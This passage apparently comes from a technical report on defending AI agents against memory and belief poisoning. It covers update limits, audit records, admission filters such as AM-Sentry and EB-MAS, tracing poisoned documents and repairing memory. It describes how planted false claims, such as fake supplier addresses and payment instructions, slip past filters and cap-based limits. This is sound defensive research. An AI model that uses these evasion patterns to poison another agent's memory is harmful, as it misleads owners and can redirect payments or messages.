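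Estimate-Verify-Update makes the agent write down what it expects, compare that with what it observed, and then restate its belief. Across three benchmarks, this raised success rates by an average of 10.4 percentage points in small models trained to do it, and by 3.3 points in a larger model that only received instructions. More reasoning alone doesn't explain the gain. On one benchmark, the larger model succeeded in 49.8% of tasks with Estimate-Verify-Update, compared with 46.3% when it was prompted to reflect several times, which used more text.

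These results come from benchmarks with no attacker and no imposed limit on the agents' updating. They show the harm a badly placed limit could do, since an agent that is slow to believe its own observations will repeat work and fail at ordinary tasks. Kawada and Kellis found that models give their own prior answers too little weight when they receive a report, while Wang and colleagues' agents gave theirs too much weight against an observation, so a single inertia setting can't correct both errors.

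### Where to apply a limit

It is better to give each channel its own limit, based on the same ratings as source trust. Claims from web pages and uploaded files can then change a belief only slowly, while a bank's confirmation or a reading from the agent's own equipment takes effect at once. The agent's own observations should be exempt from the limit only if outsiders can't alter them, which excludes output from tools that pass on other people's text.

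For each important belief, the agent can also store both the confidence that Bayes' rule gives and the capped confidence it acts on. If three contrary reports from sources trusted at 0.8 arrive in one day, the Bayesian confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.12, while the capped confidence falls only to 0.88. A gap that large is a reason to check the claim immediately. If the reports are genuine, the owner can approve the change that day instead of waiting for the capped confidence to catch up. If the claim is urgent, such as a report of a hacked account, the agent can suspend payments while it checks, which is safe whichever figure is right.

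A daily cap does not stop a slow campaign of crafted evidence, because each day's evidence fits under the cap. The agent also needs a limit on how far a belief can move in total since it was last verified. With a limit of 1.0 in log-odds, a belief verified at a probability of 0.90 could fall no lower than 0.77 until someone checked it again, whether the contrary reports arrived over a day or a year.

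All of these limits act on a stored number, which a language model may not follow. In both simulation systems, the opinions agents expressed in discussion closely matched the stored number, with correlations of about 0.96 to 0.99, but the tests didn't cover payments or other actions. The Belief Engine also gives the model recent messages and retrieved arguments, so a forged document can influence the model directly even if the stored number barely changes. For actions that matter, the software that carries them out should itself check the stored number.

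## Auditing beliefs and undoing a poisoned one

Limiting how fast a belief can change gives the owner time to find a false report, but the owner also needs a record of what changed the belief. If the agent keeps only the current claim, an auditor can see a supplier's new address but not where it came from or how the agent has used it.

### What to record about a change

Each time a belief changes, the agent's software should save the claim, the confidence before and after, the evidence, its origin, the time, the rule that produced the new confidence, and everything the agent later derives from the claim. The record below is for an invented case. The agent is 95% confident that a supplier's old contact address is still right, so it gives any new one a confidence of 0.05. Then it receives an email saying that the address has changed.

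| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The supplier's contact for orders has a new address |
| Confidence before and after | 0.05, then 0.07 |
| Evidence | Full text of one email |
| Origin | Outside sender whose identity the mail software could not confirm |
| Time | 3 March, 09:14; the email gives no end date |
| Rule applied | Bayes' rule with source trust 0.6, which multiplies the odds by 1.5 |
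| Decision | Saved as unconfirmed; the old address stays in use |
| Derived from it | Supplier summary of 4 March; draft order of 5 March, not sent |

An auditor can redo this calculation to see how much each input affected the result. With a source trust of 0.95, for example, the same email would have raised the confidence to 0.50. If the email turns out to be false, dividing the odds by 1.5 returns the confidence to 0.05. This works only if the agent just adds up independent evidence. If the agent also capped the change, let old evidence fade or adjusted its trust in another source, the auditor has to go back to the last clean state and rerun the later updates in order, leaving out the false one.

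The end date is easy to overlook. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with a payment instruction valid until 30 June. An agent that saves the instruction without the date treats it as a standing rule and in July pays an obsolete account.

The list of derived items is the hardest field to fill in. Lin and colleagues count a memory's record as complete only if it identifies the original write and every earlier version the memory depended on. The software should log these links when the agent writes something, while the model's input is still available.

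Nobody should be able to edit past entries in the log. The log also has to stay out of the agent's own searches, because it contains the text of every false claim and could return one that the owner has already deleted from the agent's memory.

### Controlling what the agent saves

When a doubtful claim arrives, the software can reject it, quarantine it or ask the user to confirm it. Rejection takes no effort from the owner, but it discards true corrections along with false claims. Quarantine keeps the claim but stops the agent from acting on it until someone checks it. Confirmation can settle the question at once, if the user knows the answer or is willing to find out.

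In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) measured how well rejection works. They simulated an office assistant that saves information from emails and calendar invitations, using five memory designs and four language models. An attacker who could only send messages tried to plant false information in 16 scenarios. Without a defence, the agents saved the false information 98% of the time, and it then changed their behaviour about 60% of the time on average. One prompt-injection filter recognised 85% of the planted texts that gave commands, but only 6% of those that made polite claims.

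Their defence, AM-Sentry, has three levels of strictness for saving a memory. The table shows how often the polite claims got through.

| Rule for saving | Planted claims saved |
|---|---|
| A-MAC, an earlier filter that judges only usefulness | 84% on average |
| Level 1: a model judges whether the memory will be useful | About 80% to nearly all, except with Llama |
| Level 2: a model scores origin, trust, type and usefulness | About 70% or more, except with Llama |
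| Level 3: seven-point checklist and a second judge | 15% on average, but 77% with Llama |

Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, rejected both honest and malicious memories at level 1 and couldn't handle the checklist at level 3. A retrieval screen, which examines memories again before the agent uses them, partly compensated for these failures. With level 3 and the screen together, attacks succeeded less than 12% of the time on the other three models and 20% on Llama.

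The published formulas help explain why level 2 did so little. It saves a memory if

$$0.6\times\text{usefulness}+0.4\times\text{trust}>0.4\quad\text{and}\quad\text{type}\times(1-\text{origin})<0.6$$

The type score is 1.0 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. The second condition therefore can't stop a false fact or a false address, whoever sent it, so Level 2 is in effect another defence against commands. For example, the email about the supplier would pass even with a trust score of zero if the judge rated the information essential.

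Level 3 has the opposite problem. It rejects any memory that scores too low on a test of whether it could cause harm or change the agent's behaviour, so it could also reject a genuine new address. Torres and colleagues found little loss of usefulness. For one memory design, the stricter settings reduced how well answers matched the reference answers by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale of 0 to 1. But that average combines facts that stayed the same during the simulated week with facts that changed, so it could hide a larger loss on true corrections. Torres and colleagues also chose the weights by intuition and didn't test attackers who knew about the defence.

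Sending such cases to the user instead would save the true corrections, but it could also produce many false alarms. Suppose one new memory in 1,000 is poisoned, and a check flags 85% of poisoned memories and 3% of clean ones. Out of 10,000 memories, it flags eight or nine poisoned ones and about 300 clean ones, so fewer than 3% of the requests concern a real attack. A user who sees that many false alarms will probably start approving everything, which makes confirmation worthless. It is better to ask only about claims that could redirect money or messages, or change what someone is allowed to do, and to quarantine the other flagged memories.

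OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists memory and context poisoning as risk ASI06 for AI agents. Lin and colleagues cite OWASP's Agent Memory Guard software as an industry reference for integrity checks, policy enforcement, snapshots and rollback. An integrity check, like the signatures in MemLineage, can't catch a claim that was already false when the agent saved it.

### Checking an update while the agent runs

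Li and colleagues propose EB-MAS, a system that keeps an agent's beliefs in a graph outside the language model. Each node holds the strength of one belief, the agent's uncertainty about it, links to the evidence, the reliability of the source, and a score for how vulnerable the belief is to manipulation.

When a message arrives, a language model proposes a change to the graph. The software then looks up where the evidence came from and treats sources with a common origin as dependent. A component called the cognitive firewall compares the evidence with signs of pressure, such as urgency, appeals to authority or unsupported repetition:

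$$m=(1-q)\times\max(r_{\text{int}},\,r_{\text{coord}})$$

Here *q* is the quality of the evidence and its source, *r*<sub>int</sub> is the pressure in the message, and *r*<sub>coord</sub> is the risk that several sources are acting together. A high mismatch *m* means strong pressure with weak support. If the pressure is 0.8 with no sign of coordination, evidence of quality 0.3 gives a mismatch of 0.56, while evidence of quality 0.9 gives 0.08. An urgent warning can therefore get through if good evidence supports it.

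The system can accept the change, reduce it, quarantine it or reject it. The largest change it allows is

$$B=\eta\,Q\,(1-u)(1-r_{\text{int}})$$

where *Q* summarises the evidence, *u* is the agent's uncertainty about the claim and η sets the scale. This formula has an odd consequence. At an uncertainty of 0.9, even perfect evidence with no pressure can produce only a tenth of the maximum change, although an agent that knows little about a subject has the most to learn. The rule protects tentative beliefs, which are the easiest to push, but a defender should expect slow learning on new subjects.

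When agents agree, a separate consensus gate, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the group's influence on each member. The gate's value falls when the agreeing sources aren't independent, have little evidence, seem to be coordinating or all belong to one cluster. If ten agents took a claim from the same web page, the gate should be near 0 and their agreement should have almost no influence.

Li and colleagues tested a prototype, EB-MAS, on 1,013 deceptive requests that combined text and images. It reduced the share of unsafe responses from a Qwen3-VL model from 67.92% to 8.19%, while wrongly blocking 1.00% of harmless cases. That 1.00% comes from only 100 harmless cases, and on a larger set of 1,013, the system wrongly blocked 2.47%. When they adjusted its threshold to keep false blocking within 1%, it blocked nothing and the unsafe rate stayed at 67.92%. With a 5% limit, the unsafe rate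 on new cases was 6.71% and the false blocking rate was 2.96%. An automatic judge decided which responses were unsafe, and a second judge agreed with it 81.67% of the time. The test measures how well the system blocks a model's unsafe answers, so it provides little information about whether false evidence can change an agent's beliefs.

In 400 tool and memory attacks, an agent built on GPT-4o-mini chose the attacker's tool in 6.50% of cases without a defence and 0.00% with EB-MAS. A plain list of trusted tools also reduced this to 0.00%, and neither defence blocked a legitimate tool. The attack worked in only 26 cases without a defence, so this test could hardly show any advantage of a belief graph.

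Another test, with GPT-4o-mini, is more relevant to crafted evidence. Over four rounds, the attacks repeated claims from one origin, passed off related sources as separate ones, or gradually changed a belief through a trusted source. Honest updates were similar to the attacks in number of sources and stated reliability.

| Defence | Unsafe updates saved, of 240 | Honest updates blocked, of 219 |
|---|---|---|
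| None | 74 | 0 |
| List of verified origins | 24 | 0 |
| Classifier based on provenance | 20 | 10 |
| EB-MAS without its checks on shared origins and accumulated change | 74 | 0 |
| Full EB-MAS | 0 | 0 |

Without those two checks, EB-MAS did no better than no defence, so the firewall's other parts prevented nothing in this test. All 20 of the classifier's failures involved gradual change through a trusted source, which supports comparing a belief with all the evidence gathered for it, not just the latest report. Li and colleagues removed the two checks together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. They also built the attacks around the weaknesses that the checks address, and haven't yet tested forged provenance or a corrupted registry of sources.

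Their paper also includes simulations in which EB-MAS resists gradual reframing and the Werewolf trick of betraying an accomplice. They assumed the rules for how the simulated beliefs change, so the results illustrate the design but aren't evidence about real agents.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Some false claims will get past every check, and the owner may learn of one only when the agent gives a wrong answer. RAGForensics, a system described by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, starts from that answer and looks for the documents responsible:

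1. A user reports the question and the wrong answer.
2. The system runs the question through the agent's own retriever and takes the top results, for example five.
3. A language model reads each result and decides whether it would lead to the wrong answer.
4. The system removes the documents it flags and searches again, because the next results may also be poisoned.
5. It stops once it has found as many clean documents as the agent normally retrieves.

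The method doesn't need to search the whole store, because a planted document only works if it ranks highly for the question. Zhang and colleagues report that the method was effective against three attacks in benchmark tests on three datasets, and withstood two more attacks designed to evade it.

RAGForensics instructs the language model to ignore its background knowledge when judging a document. The system can therefore flag a forgery on a subject that knowledge doesn't cover, but it also flags documents that support the reported answer even if nobody wrote them to deceive. An outdated honest page would look the same as a forgery. An attacker might even report a correct answer as wrong to try to get the honest documents behind it removed. Before deleting anything, the owner should therefore confirm that the answer is wrong, using a record outsiders can't change.

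Misleading selections of true facts are harder to trace, because there may be no single document that supports the false conclusion. The search also covers only the reported question, so if it finds a planted document, the investigator should look up which account added it and examine everything else from that account.

### The order of repair

Once the investigator has found the false claim, the order of the cleanup steps matters, because a running agent can make new copies of the claim.

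1. Stop new writes to memory and shared stores, and suspend any action that depends on the claim. Close open sessions too, since their summaries and plans may contain it.
2. Find the first write, then any other material from the same origin.
3. Remove the entry and everything derived from it, including summaries, search indexes, saved procedures and copies in other agents' memories.
4. Reset source trust. The source of the false claim loses the trust it gained from reports wrongly recorded as correct, and honest sources regain any trust they lost by contradicting it.
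5. Restore confidence by rerunning the updates from the last clean state with only the clean evidence, and save the correct value if someone has verified it.
6. Retest the agent in new sessions before allowing it to write again.

Honest sources are easy to forget in step 4. In the earlier example of an agent that saved only trust scores, four true reports that contradicted a planted belief lowered the honest source's estimated chance of being reliable from 0.50 to 0.04. If the owner deletes the belief but leaves that score, the agent will still nearly ignore the source best able to correct it, because the source's next report will multiply the odds by only about 1.1 instead of 3.

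None of these steps can reverse a payment or recall an email. The record of derived items should therefore include actions, so the owner knows whom to contact.

### Whether deletion removes the influence

A case in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) shows why step 5 is necessary. An agent had misrecorded the name of a button on a web page. The error was in three memories: the original observation, a statement derived from it and a short saved answer. Several repair methods deleted all three, but the agent still failed to give the right name, and with one method it gave the same wrong name. The paper's method deleted the memories, reran the affected steps and saved corrected versions, after which the agent answered correctly. This is a single example, but it shows that deleting the faulty memories doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

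Chen and colleagues measured repair on a larger scale, with 310 cases on each of 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and language model. After an agent had saved a malicious memory, they gave it a neutral request to clean up, without identifying the memory. In 56.1% of poisoned cases, the agents removed or neutralised the malicious content and kept all the legitimate memories they were supposed to keep. Results with other memory systems differed by up to 41.3 percentage points from those with the agent program's built-in memory.

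The 56.1% may be optimistic for an attack found late. Chen and colleagues tested repair on a copy of the memory from before the agent had used the false claim, so the agent hadn't yet written reports or procedures based on it. But an owner who keeps good records could point to the exact entry, which should be easier than asking the agent to find it.

*memorywire* (2026), which describes a common format for agent memory operations, poisoned a memory with 30 entries and scored each repair method on how much poison it removed, how many useful memories it kept, and whether the poison came back. Wiping the memory and doing nothing both score zero. Recording each entry's origin helped more than anything else measured. But no automatic method could remove an instruction embedded in an otherwise true memory from a trusted source without destroying legitimate content, so *memorywire* quarantines those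 entries for a person to review. The test used the paper's own benchmark, and results may differ for other memory systems.

Removing everything derived from a false claim can also destroy a lot of good material. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that counts everything in the model's context when it wrote a memory as a source of that memory. When the agent summarised whole sessions, deleting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories, and a question-answering score fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When it summarised four turns at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8%, and the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7. An agent that writes short summaries from few sources therefore loses much less when a false claim is removed. The owner can recover some of the lost material by having the agent rewrite the deleted summaries from the remaining sources.

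Restoring an earlier snapshot of the whole memory avoids tracing each derived item, but it also loses all the legitimate information the agent has learned since. It can also bring back information that the owner deleted for other reasons. Lin and colleagues specify that a restored memory must still reflect later deletions and changes in who may see what.

The best comparison for the retest is a copy of the agent that never saw the false claim, a method that Lin and colleagues report from a benchmark called AfterDeleteBench. Suppose the repaired agent gives the supplier's false address a confidence of 0.12, and the unexposed copy gives it 0.05. Although 0.12 is low, it is still 0.95 higher in log-odds than the copy's confidence, so the repair probably missed a summary or a trust score. The tester should also let the agent do some ordinary work and measure again, because a leftover record of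 the false claim may come back only when a later task retrieves it.
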